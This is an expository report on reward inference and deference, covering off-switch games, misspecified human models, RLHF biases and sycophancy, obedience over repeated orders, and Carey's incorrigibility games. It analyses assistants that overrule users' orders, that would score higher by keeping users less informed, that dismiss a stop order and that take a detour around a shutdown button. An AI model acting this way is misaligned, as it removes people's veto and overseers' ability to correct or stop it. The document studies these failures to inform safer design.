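A second method, which looks for a single best estimate of the reward function, gave similar results. An assistant driving by this estimate achieved 94 to 98 percent of the possible return if it had learned from a short-sighted driver, and 86 percent if it had learned from the driver who planned furthest ahead. These figures are somewhat inflated because Chan and colleagues started the search at the true reward function to keep it from getting stuck.

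They also proved that the gap can be as wide as possible. Suppose a person chooses between an option worth nothing and one worth a positive whole number θ. If she is rational, she always takes the second and reveals nothing more about θ. If she is noisily rational, the probability that she takes it is different for every θ, so an assistant that knew β and this probability could work out θ exactly. In practice, the assistant would have to estimate the probability from many choices, and for large θ the probabilities are so close to 1 that telling them apart would take a very long time.

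Uncertainty about the facts can similarly help reveal a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyzes people who make yes-or-no decisions on incomplete evidence, and whose preferences are how they weigh false positives against false negatives. People with very different preferences make the same decision when the evidence is conclusive, but can decide differently when it is doubtful. The paper proves that doubtful cases can identify a person's exact preferences even if she decides suboptimally.

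None of this strengthens the incentive to accept shutdown. To decide about one hotel, the assistant only needs to know whether that hotel is better than nothing, and a rational Alice always answers this correctly, so no bias can raise Δ above its value for a rational Alice. An irrational Alice can, however, reveal how much she likes a hotel, which is useful for later choices.

All these gains also depend on the assistant having the right model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an assistant that assumed every biased planner was noisily rational. It often did worse than an assistant that ignored the behavior and kept its initial belief. On the grid, a short-sighted walker may head for a poor reward because a better one lies too far ahead for her to consider. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the poor reward is nearly as good as the better one, and more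 such data makes it more confident.

The harm from the wrong model was much greater than the differences between biases under the right one. But the model did not have to be perfect. In many cases, assistants that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong, or that confused two forms of short-sightedness, learned much more than one that assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues conclude that it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. However, their simulated humans had one bias each, while real people have several at once, including some that psychologists have yet to describe.

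### Temptation and false beliefs

An assistant will rarely know a person's biases in advance, so it has to infer them along with her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that does this for people who may hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. The program models many possible people, each with her own preferences, beliefs, noise level and attitude to the future, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is given the observed person's actions.

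The program represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and d is measured in days, a person would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts as $55. She would also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these count as $3.44 and $3.23, but when the thirtieth day arrives she would switch to the $100.

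The same reversal can happen on a walk to lunch. Suppose a donut is worth 10 when the walker eats it and −8 a step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 3 at first and 5 a step later. The café is better in total, by 8 to 2. She starts three steps from one donut shop and six from the café. At these distances the café looks slightly better to her, by 1.05 to 0.9. But her route passes a second donut shop two steps before the café. When she reaches that shop, the donut counts as 6 and the café as 2.25, so she goes in.

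If she had wanted a donut all along, it is hard to explain why she ended up at the second donut shop, because the first was closer. Evans and colleagues' program infers from a walk like this one that she either is very erratic or set out for the café without foreseeing the temptation. In the second case, she must value the café more than the donut, but not by enough to have resisted.

Other people foresee the temptation and take a longer route to avoid it. Evans and colleagues gave the program three walks by one person. Two ended at a donut shop, and one ended at the café by the longer route. The program gave a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that she prefers donuts because she went there more often, and treated the detour as noise.

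When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54 percent (plus or minus 7 points) thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to the program's answer but also to an even split. Their other experiments give better support. In one, 120 people who had seen evidence that a walker liked the café rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it as the best explanations of her two routes. These experiments test whether the program reasons as people do, not whether either is right about what somebody wants, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards of comparison.

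If a noodle shop on the long route is closed, the walker has another possible reason for going that way. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The program gives this explanation substantial weight if she probably believed the shop was open. One walk isn't enough to tell whether she was avoiding donuts or looking for noodles, and people who wrote their own explanations for it gave both.

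An assistant that reasons this way has a new justification for disobeying. If the walker stops at the donut shop and tells it to order, it may attribute her instruction to temptation and steer her to the café. That could be the right decision if the goal is to maximize her total reward, but observation alone did not establish that goal. Evans and colleagues assume that her real preferences are the undiscounted ones, which means favoring what she wanted when she planned the walk over what she wants at the shop door.

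### Rational people with missing facts

People who reason perfectly still make predictable mistakes if they lack a fact that the assistant has. In the operating-system example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the user knows only her version, 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows only whether its code for deleting her files is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

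| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 weighs a gain of 3 against a loss of 5 from a crash, and refuses. A user with version 2.0 weighs a loss of 1 against a gain of 5, and approves. The average payoff is 1.

This user refuses legacy code that would work and approves legacy code that would fail. She behaves exactly like the reversed Alice, even though she makes the best decision her information allows. Asking her about legacy code is worth −0.5 and running it immediately is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5. The best assistant therefore runs legacy code without asking and consults her only about modern code, which raises the average payoff to 1.75.

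If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would decide correctly in all four cases, the average would be 2, and the assistant could always ask. The paper proves a general version of this. If the assistant has no useful information that the human lacks, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant always defers, even if neither of them knows everything. If the human has no useful information that the assistant lacks, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never defers. The original off-switch game meets the first condition, because the assistant there knows nothing that the human does not.

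### Why partial remedies can backfire

The paper shows that an assistant can defer less to a better-informed human, using a variant of the example with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two new kinds of code. If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks her. If she sees the whole number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Her extra knowledge lets her refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1. Those choices are right for the kind of code the assistant still asks about but backwards for the other kind, so the pair does best if the assistant never asks her about that other kind.

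Limited communication can have the same effect. In another example, the assistant has one of three pieces of code. Two are rare and very harmful on the wrong machine, and the third is common and matters little. If the assistant can send no message, it always asks, and the user approves only on the one type of machine where all three work. Now let it attach one of two labels to its request. The best use of the labels is to tell the two dangerous pieces of code apart. Asking about the common code under either label would make that label ambiguous, so the assistant runs the common code without asking. With a third label, it could always ask again. Since the common code can make up nearly all cases, one extra label can turn an assistant that always asks into one that hardly ever does. (With the payoffs that the paper prints, always asking does equally well when there are two labels. Raising one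 payoff of the common code by half breaks the tie, and the result then holds.)

The assistant still asks about the code that could do the most harm, and the user's expected payoff goes up, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The paper's concern is that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so an assistant that bypasses them to maximize it could do harm that the calculation misses. The paper does not establish how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

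The assistant would still bypass the user with the files if she drew no conclusions from being asked, because she would make the same choices. This addresses a possible concern that the results demand too much of the human. In an optimal pair, she knows the assistant's strategy and can draw conclusions from the fact that it asked. Finding such a pair is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

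For people who draw no such conclusions, extra knowledge can lower the payoff. In one of the paper's examples, a user who can tell three situations apart approves in only one of them, and the average payoff is 0.33. If she cannot distinguish that situation from a riskier one, she approves in both. The assistant then switches itself off whenever its own information indicates too much risk, and the average rises to 0.5. An assistant that could choose what she sees would therefore score higher on her own reward function by keeping her less informed.

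## Wrong models of human error

In the examples so far, the assistant has known how Alice errs. In practice it would have to assume a model of her errors, usually noisy rationality. If her mistakes all go in the same direction, an assistant that assumes they are random will take them as evidence of what she wants.

### How a habit turns into a preference

Suppose Alice orders either fries or a salad every evening. Overall, the salad is worth 10 more to her than the fries, but by dinner time she is hungry and orders fries 70 percent of the time. An assistant watching her considers two possibilities, that the salad is worth 10 more or that the fries are, and starts out 90 percent sure that it is the salad. It also assumes that she is noisily rational with a β of 10, so it expects her to order the better meal 73 percent of the time and the worse one 27 percent.

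Under this model, each order of fries multiplies the odds that she prefers fries by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each salad divides them by the same number. After ten evenings with seven orders of fries and three salads, the odds have risen by a factor of about 55, from 1:9 to 6:1.

Suppose the assistant's model instead accounts for the temptation. In this model, an Alice who prefers salad still orders fries 70 percent of the time, and an Alice who prefers fries orders them 95 percent of the time. Her salad orders are now the strongest evidence of her preference, because an Alice who prefers fries would rarely order salad.

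| Evenings watched | Fries and salads ordered | Belief that she prefers fries, assuming noise | Belief that she prefers fries, allowing for temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 7 and 3 | 86% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 14 and 6 | 99.7% | 0.02% |

Both assistants apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same orders, and both become more confident as they see more. If the first assistant considered every possible difference in value, it would conclude that fries are worth 8.5 more, because at that difference its model predicts that the person orders fries on 70 percent of evenings. Its standard error would be about 2.2 after 100 evenings and 0.2 after 10,000. More data reduces the uncertainty due to chance but not the error due to the assumption.

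Knowing the kind of bias may not be enough either. The walker who gave in to the donut shop discounted the future hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behavior of such people generally reveals too little about their reward function to determine which course of action is best for them.

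### When the model is almost right

Ordering fries 70 percent of the time is far from the 27 percent the assistant expected. No model of people will be perfect, so what happens when the model is nearly right is more important. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) gave a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one.

In this setting, a number or list of numbers θ fixes the reward function, and the assistant picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its human model. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero if the two match. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

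The pessimistic answer is a theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. Take any human model and any set of observed actions. There is always a possible person whose behavior differs from the model by as little as we like, for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, and whose true θ is far from the inferred one. "Far" here means as far as the range of θ roughly allows. (The paper puts the squared error above half of its largest possible value. If the inferred θ is in the middle of the range, the squared error cannot exceed a quarter of that value, so a quarter is the most that the theorem can promise.)

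In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. If θ is near 0 she likes low numbers, and if θ is near 1 she likes high ones. The assistant sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is about 1. But her θ may be near 0, and she may have a quirk that makes her a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from a tiny interval next to 1. If that interval is a trillionth wide, she picks from it only about once in 1,700 tries, so the model describes her almost perfectly. The pick still counts as her most likely action, because the definition compares probability densities at single points and hers is highest there.

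The proof places an interval like this around every action in the data. In effect, this means choosing the person's quirks after seeing what she did. If her quirks were fixed in advance, she would soon do other things that revealed her real θ. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice, which seems right.

Their optimistic answer is a bound on the average squared error:

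E[(inferred θ − true θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the divergence between the person's behavior and the assistant's model of it, averaged over the situations she gets into. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Under this assumption, the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downward everywhere, and c is its minimum curvature.

Alice's dinners satisfy this assumption. Let θ be how much more she values fries than salad, so its true value is −10, and suppose the assistant considers values between −10 and 10. Then c is about 0.002. If a mild temptation raised her share of fries from 27 to 32 percent, the assistant would infer −7.5, an error of 2.5. That is just inside the bound, and the assistant would still know that she prefers salad. At 70 percent fries, the error is 18.5 and the bound is 20, the full width of the range. The theorem therefore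 protects against small errors in the human model but not against a strong temptation.

### Whether the assumptions are plausible

Log-concavity means, intuitively, that as θ rises, an action that has started to lose its appeal must not regain it. If somebody prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never turn her toward vanilla. Noisy rationality meets this condition for a single choice between two options, but can violate it when people plan ahead. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample with a close-to-optimal person on a grid of nine cells, where going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

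The assumption is also stronger than the intuition suggests. As written, it applies to every action in every situation, so it fails if there is even one situation in which she would behave the same whatever she wanted, though an average over situations would be enough for the argument. Also, c shrinks as the range of possible values grows, because people who care a lot nearly always choose the same way and so reveal little about how much they care. If the assistant allowed for values from −50 to 50 in the dinner example, the bound would be about 30 times looser.

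With unlimited data, the bound holds even if only the assistant's own model is log-concave. Designers can check that condition but not D, because D compares the person with the model at her true reward, which nobody knows. Alice's 70 percent fits the noisy model perfectly at a θ of 8.5, so designers can't tell from her orders alone that D is large.

Hong and colleagues also bound D for two particular biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about how actions work. For short-sightedness, D is at most

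2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where γ is the discount factor that the assistant assumes and γ′ is the person's own. The bound goes to zero as the two factors approach each other, but its constants are enormous. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it comes to 500, which is far too large to rule anything out.

The experiments are more reassuring than these constants. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could go past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Her moves went in the wrong direction 30 percent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the assistant assumed they were noisily rational when it inferred the value of the goal. The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally. The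 same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the assistant inferred the position of the landing pad from the actions of simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

In the test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander and tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single program to imitate all ten, then gave the assistant a series of human models that each mixed near-optimal play with this imitation. The assistant located the landing pad more accurately as the mixture came closer to the imitation, and no small error in the model led to a very inaccurate guess.

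This is good evidence that inference does not collapse as soon as the model contains a mistake. It is weaker evidence about how modeling would go in practice, because each model in the series moved directly toward the right answer, and researchers who do not know the right answer cannot arrange that. Pooling ten players also averages out their individual quirks, and in all of these tests the assistant already knew everything about the reward except one number.

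### Which departures are harmless

The distance between two reward functions can be a poor measure of how much harm a mistake does. If the fries are worth 0.01 more to Alice and the assistant infers that they are worth 0.01 less, the distance is tiny, but the assistant will order the wrong meal every evening. If it multiplies all her values by 1,000, every choice it makes for her will still be right, even though the distance is huge. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask whether the inferred reward function leads to the right choices. They assume that the assistant has unlimited data and finds a reward function that explains the person's behavior under its human model.

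The more lenient of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same best courses of action as the true one. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality meets this standard exactly when the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action more often than any other. Errors at a constant rate are therefore harmless by this standard, as is assuming the wrong noise level. Alice's habit is harmful because she orders the worse meal more often than the better one. If she had ordered fries only 49 percent of the time, the assistant would still have correctly inferred which meal she prefers.

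The strict standard requires the two reward functions to rank all courses of action in the same order, and the only error it allows in the model of human behavior is a wrong noise level. Suppose Alice books the best of three hotels 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. The assistant will conclude that the other two are equally good, although one of them may be awful. This mistake matters only when the best hotel is full and the assistant has to choose between the other two.

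An assistant that assumes perfect rationality does worst, since even by the lenient standard it can tolerate no departure at all.

Small errors in the assistant's model of how people weigh the future, or of what they think their actions will do, turned out to be surprisingly dangerous. Suppose Alice can give up 985 units of reward now to gain 1,000 next year. She values next year's rewards at 98 percent, so to her the trade is worth 980 − 985 = −5, and she usually turns it down. The assistant assumes that she values them at 99 percent, the rate that would serve her best. At that rate the trade is worth +5, but her refusals lead the assistant to infer a reward function in which it is worth −5. A gap between the two rates one tenth as large would do the same harm if the rewards were ten times larger.

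In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct choices. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that this cannot be guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all courses of action identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means the rankings are more or less unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the standard human models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. The same is true if the model is wrong about the effects of the person's actions.

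The paper illustrates the second result with a grid on which a slippery floor turns a third of steps to the right into diagonal steps up and another third into diagonal steps down. One reward function might give +1 for each of the three outcomes, and another might give −1 for going straight right and +2 for each diagonal. Both average +1 for a step to the right on the slippery floor, so a person who believes the floor is slippery behaves identically under either. On a dry floor, the same step earns +1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

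Arbitrarily small changes in behavior can correspond to nearly opposite reward functions, according to a further theorem. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the paper's explanation relies on people with almost nothing at stake, who behave much the same whichever option they slightly prefer. The 0-to-1 scale ignores the size of the stakes, so reversing a slight preference counts as the largest possible error.

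These results all describe the worst case over every conceivable reward function. The course example requires large sums that nearly cancel, and an assistant with good reason to think such sums are rare could do much better. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this but point out that anyone who rules out reward functions in advance must be sure the true one is not among them. They conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and perhaps combine it with other kinds of data.

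They also criticize Hong and colleagues. They call log-concavity "a rather opaque condition", and they think the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best is false in most real cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer paper that unifies their results, repeats both objections.

The two results are compatible, however. Hong and colleagues found a smooth relationship between short-sightedness and reward error in a task with one unknown number, where the reward could not include large hidden costs and benefits that cancel. Skalse and Abate allowed any reward function. The danger of a slightly wrong model therefore depends on how much the assistant already knows about what people can want. An assistant for general use would know much less than the one in the grid worlds, though it would not have to treat every reward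 function as possible.

### Options that the person never saw

An assistant can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) begins with a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes she noticed both bags concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

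In the worst case, the assistant infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose Alice wants a cheap hotel, but her phone shows her only two, at $200 and $220, and she takes the one at $200. The assistant thinks she chose among hotels at $100, $120 and $200, and so picked the most expensive. If each dollar changes her utility by one unit and β is 50, this choice counts 10 to 1 in favor of her liking high prices. With the correct list, it would have counted 1.5 to 1 in favor of her liking low ones.

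Freedman and colleagues produced the same reversal in simulation. A simulated person demonstrating a route across a grid had only bad routes available, so she took the one with slightly less lava. The assistant assumed that she could have taken shorter routes with less lava, and inferred that she wanted a long route through as much lava as possible.

This happens when the two lists overlap, each contains something the other lacks, and the best option is only on the assistant's list. In 24 random cases like this, the assistant lost an average of 2.06 points, and 24.7 in the worst case, compared with an assistant that knew the right list. When the assistant's list contained everything on the person's list plus a better option, the average loss was 0.23. When the best option was on both lists, the average loss was close to zero. The median loss was zero in every category, so most wrong lists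 did no harm, though a few caused large losses.

The paper also proves that wrong lists can be neutral on average. If the person would choose the same option from her list as from the assistant's, swapping the two lists turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. They were equally likely for the random lists in the experiments, but there is no obvious reason they would be for people, who probably overlook options more often than they find ones the assistant missed. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the assistant lost 0.67.

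Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a long list. In the hotel example, adding the $220 hotel to the assistant's list reduces the false evidence from 10:1 to about 5:1. But the assistant still draws the wrong conclusion, because it treats the $100 hotel as an option she rejected. The same kind of error occurs in the peanuts example, where the list was too long from the start.

### Comparisons between answers

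Developers who train language models on human preferences rely on much the same human model. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model assigns each answer a score r such that

P(annotator prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is noisy rationality with β = 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the field, lists ways people violate it. A person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and different annotators can want different things. Identifying the kinds of annotators takes rankings of three or more answers, because comparisons between pairs are not enough.

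Annotators' errors commonly lean in one direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that longer answers look more helpful and that annotators may prefer a fluent wrong answer. If they choose the fluent wrong answer over a plain correct one 55 percent of the time, the reward model will score the wrong answer 0.2 higher. Hiring more annotators will make the estimate of that gap more precise but won't remove it.

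Training then magnifies the difference. The standard method multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp((r₁ − r₂)/λ), where λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. If the two answers were equally likely at first and λ is 0.05, the trained model will give the wrong one 98 percent of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyzes this effect for any reward that mixes what people would accept with something spurious. In one of its examples, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

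*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, using the case of distressed annotators, that a large pool of annotators need not dilute such errors. People who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction, so their errors remain after averaging and enter the learned reward. The paper's figures are illustrative, not measured, so it explains how the problem could arise but doesn't show how large it is.

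*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which two reasonable summaries of inconsistent preferences disagree about which of two groups of answers people favor. The preferences among the four possible answers contain a cycle, in which b beats d 98 percent of the time, d beats c 94 percent of the time, and c beats b 64 percent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. People favor the first group by average log-odds, but the fitted reward scores it lower, so the reward model seems to get the direction of their preferences wrong. However, the fitted reward agrees with a count of wins weighted by how often the answers occur, in which the first group wins only 48 percent of its comparisons with the second. The disagreement between summaries is a weaker result than an outright reversal of people's preferences.

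### From a wrong reward to a lost veto

The assistant calculates Δ from its own beliefs, so a wrong inference can change whether it asks Alice without anything changing about her. Suppose the assistant that misread her dinners now takes over the ordering. It can order fries, order a salad, or propose fries and let her decide. If q is its probability that she prefers fries, then

Δ = 10 × (min(q, 1 − q) − 0.27)

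because it expects her to decide wrongly 27 percent of the time. It asks her only if q is between 27 and 73 percent. After ten evenings q is 86 percent, so it orders fries without asking. Left to herself, she would at least have had a salad on three evenings out of ten. Being asked at breakfast, before she is hungry, might have protected her completely, but an assistant this sure of itself has no reason to ask her then either.

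The assistant can also infer the wrong reward and still defer. If it thinks that a hotel's value to Alice is between −40 and 60 when the true range is −10 to 90, it underestimates the hotel but keeps asking her because it remains unsure. The size of its error matters less here than its confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that assistants tended to be overconfident when they assumed too short a list of options and underconfident when they assumed too long a list. That gives designers a second reason to prefer long lists.

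Deference also survives if the assistant believes that Alice will make the decision at hand correctly. Δ then cannot be negative, however mistaken the assistant's beliefs about her reward are. Perfect rationality is thus the safest assumption for letting people say no, even though it is the most fragile one for working out what they want. However, letting Alice say no does not ensure that she will. If she is tempted and the assistant asks her about fries at dinner time, she will approve them 70 percent of the time.

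Even the departures that Skalse and Abate class as harmless can remove the incentive. Suppose Alice errs 5 percent of the time regardless of the stakes, and the assistant assumes noisy rationality with a β of 10. Whenever it sees her choose one outcome over another 95 percent of the time, it infers a difference in value of about 29. It will infer 29 for a pleasant weekend and −29 for a catastrophe that is worth −1,000 to her. Both signs are right, so it would make the right choice in any decision it has already watched her make.

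The assistant now considers a new plan with a 96 percent chance of the weekend and a 4 percent chance of the catastrophe. With the true values, going ahead without asking her would be worth about −12, and asking would clearly be best. With the inferred values, the plan looks good, and asking is worthwhile only if she errs no more than 4 percent of the time. The assistant expects her to err 5 percent of the time, so it goes ahead without asking.

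## Obedience over many rounds

An assistant that works for Alice for years learns from every order she gives, and what it learns affects how it responds to the next one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how an assistant's obedience changes as it receives more orders.

### Why obedience falls

In each round of their game, the human gives an order, and the assistant hears it before choosing what to do. The options change from round to round, but the reward function stays the same. The reward is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as a hotel's price and its distance from the station, and only the human knows the weights.

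Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the assistant does what the human ordered. Their autonomy advantage is the average reward that the human gains when the assistant makes its own choices instead of following her orders:

A = E[reward of the action taken − reward of the action ordered]

(The paper's symbol for this is Δ, which already stands for the deference incentive in this report.) An assistant that always obeys has an A of zero, so an assistant must sometimes disobey her orders to do better than them.

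Suppose Alice chooses between a quiet hotel and a central one on every trip. She always prefers the same type, which is worth 10 more to her, but she orders the other by mistake 10 percent of the time. The assistant knows this error rate and starts with even odds on which type she prefers. Each order multiplies the odds in favor of that type by nine, so the assistant's best policy is to book whichever type she has ordered more often, counting the current order. It therefore obeys her first order. If she orders quiet hotels on the first two trips and a central one on the third, the odds are still 9 to 1 for quiet, and it books the quiet one. After many trips, it hardly ever books the wrong type. By then it obeys about 90 percent of her orders, and A is about 1 per trip.

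Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The best possible assistant averages the weights it considers possible, in proportion to their probability, and takes the best action under that average. It obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. An order from a rational human rules out any weights under which another action would be better, so the action she ordered is best under all the weights that remain. If she errs at a steady rate, the assistant eventually learns the weights well enough to recognize her errors, and the rate at which it obeys converges to the rate at which her orders are optimal.

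In the one-shot game, an assistant that was unsure enough about what Alice wants would let her decide, even though she sometimes makes mistakes. Over many rounds, the assistant eventually stops carrying out her mistaken orders, even if her error rate is tiny. She may have no reason to mind, since those orders would have left her worse off.

The paper's simulations used 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2, with weights and features drawn from normal distributions. The simulated human gave the best order roughly half the time. The assistant earned more reward than a blindly obedient one would have, and its obedience fell until it followed her only when her order was optimal. Noisier humans had more to gain from a disobedient assistant in the end, but the gain took longer to arrive because they gave the assistant poorer evidence.

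This assistant only learns from orders and never defers to them, so its obedience measures how often they convince it.

### Wrong noise levels and missing features

A full probability distribution over the weights is expensive to compute, so Milli and colleagues also studied assistants that act on a single estimate. A maximum-likelihood assistant picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable and ignores any prior. After one order, it picks weights under which that order was the best choice, if such weights exist. The paper proves that if any assistant that acts on an estimate of the weights would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood one would too. (The proof caps the size of the weights, because larger weights always fit a single order better.)

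This is consistent with the signalling-game simulations described earlier, in which an assistant with a single estimate never deferred. That assistant had to decide whether to consult the human at all, and with one estimate it expected to gain nothing by doing so. Here the human gives her order regardless, and the assistant's estimate changes in response.

The maximum-likelihood assistant also behaves the same if it has the wrong noise level, β, because a wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the best action unchanged. The Bayes-optimal assistant lacks this robustness, because β determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh its prior. Suppose it is at first 90 percent sure that Alice prefers quiet hotels, and she orders a central one. If it thinks she errs 5 percent of the time, her order brings the odds to about 2 to 1 in favor of central, and it obeys.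 If it thinks she errs 20 percent of the time, her order only lowers the odds to 9 to 4 in favor of quiet, and it overrules her. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the maximum-likelihood method. That method is robust only to errors about the amount of noise, though, and they acknowledge that people are not really noisily rational.

Mistakes about what people care about matter more. Suppose Alice needs a step-free entrance, but the assistant's model has no feature for this. The assistant will treat her refusals of hotels with steps as random errors and may overrule them. In the simulations, assistants with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Assistants with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, because they could find a preference to explain almost any order. They still did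 better than if they had always obeyed, and with enough experience they reached the full autonomy advantage. The paper concludes that designers should err on the side of too many features.

The paper also proposes a test for missing features, based on how the maximum-likelihood assistant obeys first orders. For an initial period, ten orders in the experiment, the assistant obeys every order. It then checks whether it would have followed each of those orders if it had seen no other. With the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is no too often, some orders make no sense under any weights the assistant can represent, and it stays obedient permanently. In the simulations, this assistant did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

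However, an assistant that lacks only one of the ten features would always pass the test, because when nine features describe ten random options, every option is the best one for some set of weights. Given enough experience in the simulation, such an assistant would still earn about 95 percent of the best possible reward, whereas obeying the noisy human earns about two-thirds. But the simulation draws every weight from the same distribution, so a single missing feature rarely dominates. If the missing feature were the color of the sky in Russell's climate example, the assistant could pass the test and then overrule the people who objected to an orange sky.

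### A sign error and a shutdown button

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects more broadly that results of this kind assume the assistant's code is correct, whereas people want a shutdown button mostly for cases where it isn't. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Carey constructs a series of small games in which a programming error makes an assistant incorrigible.

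In the simplest game, the assistant chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and gives orders. With correct code, the assistant can infer θ from her order, and she gets 1.5 on average.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the assistant calculates the value of the risky plan as 2 + 52θ. The result is either 2 or 54, so the assistant carries out the plan no matter what she orders. In half of these cases θ is 1, so she has a 5 percent chance of losing 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. All the other cases contribute at most 1.45. The game is now worth at most −1.05 to her, so she would be better off without the assistant.

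A shutdown button does not help if the assistant decides whether to respond to it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty assistant calculates that continuing is worth at least 2. It is as uncertain about θ as a working assistant would be, but its reward function ranks the risky plan best for both values of θ, so nothing she could reveal about θ would change its choice.

The assistant can dismiss the human's order to stop even if she is perfectly rational, because it allows for human error. It assumes that she gives a random order less than 1 percent of the time. Since a rational person would not order a stop under either value of θ, the assistant can only explain the order as one of her random ones.

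Suppose instead that the programmers hard-code the assistant to stop when told. If the human always orders the safe plan, and orders a stop if the assistant disobeys, she gets 1 when the code is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.9 on average. If she used the stop only when θ is 1, the game would be worth 1.45, nearly as much as with perfect code.

The result depends on numbers that Carey chose to make the point. Without a hard-coded stop, the game is still worth playing if the probability of a sign error is below about 6 percent. Carey argues that some kind of programming error is realistic but does not estimate how likely one is. The game does show that uncertainty about the reward cannot protect people from an error in the part of the assistant that interprets that uncertainty.

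### Routing around the button

The hard-coded stop works only if the assistant reaches a point where the human can use it. Carey next lets the assistant reach the risky plan by a second route that avoids the button. A faulty assistant takes this route, and the game has a negative value again.

The incentive to take the detour comes from the assumption that the human is only approximately rational. The faulty assistant thinks the risky plan is good for her in every case, so if it thought she never erred, it would expect her never to press the button and would have no reason to prefer either route. Because it expects an occasional mistaken press, it gains a little by staying out of her reach. With an error rate below 1 percent and an average value of 28 for the plan, the assistant expects the button to reduce that value by less than 0.3, and it would stay on the route with the button if the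 detour reduced the value by more than this.

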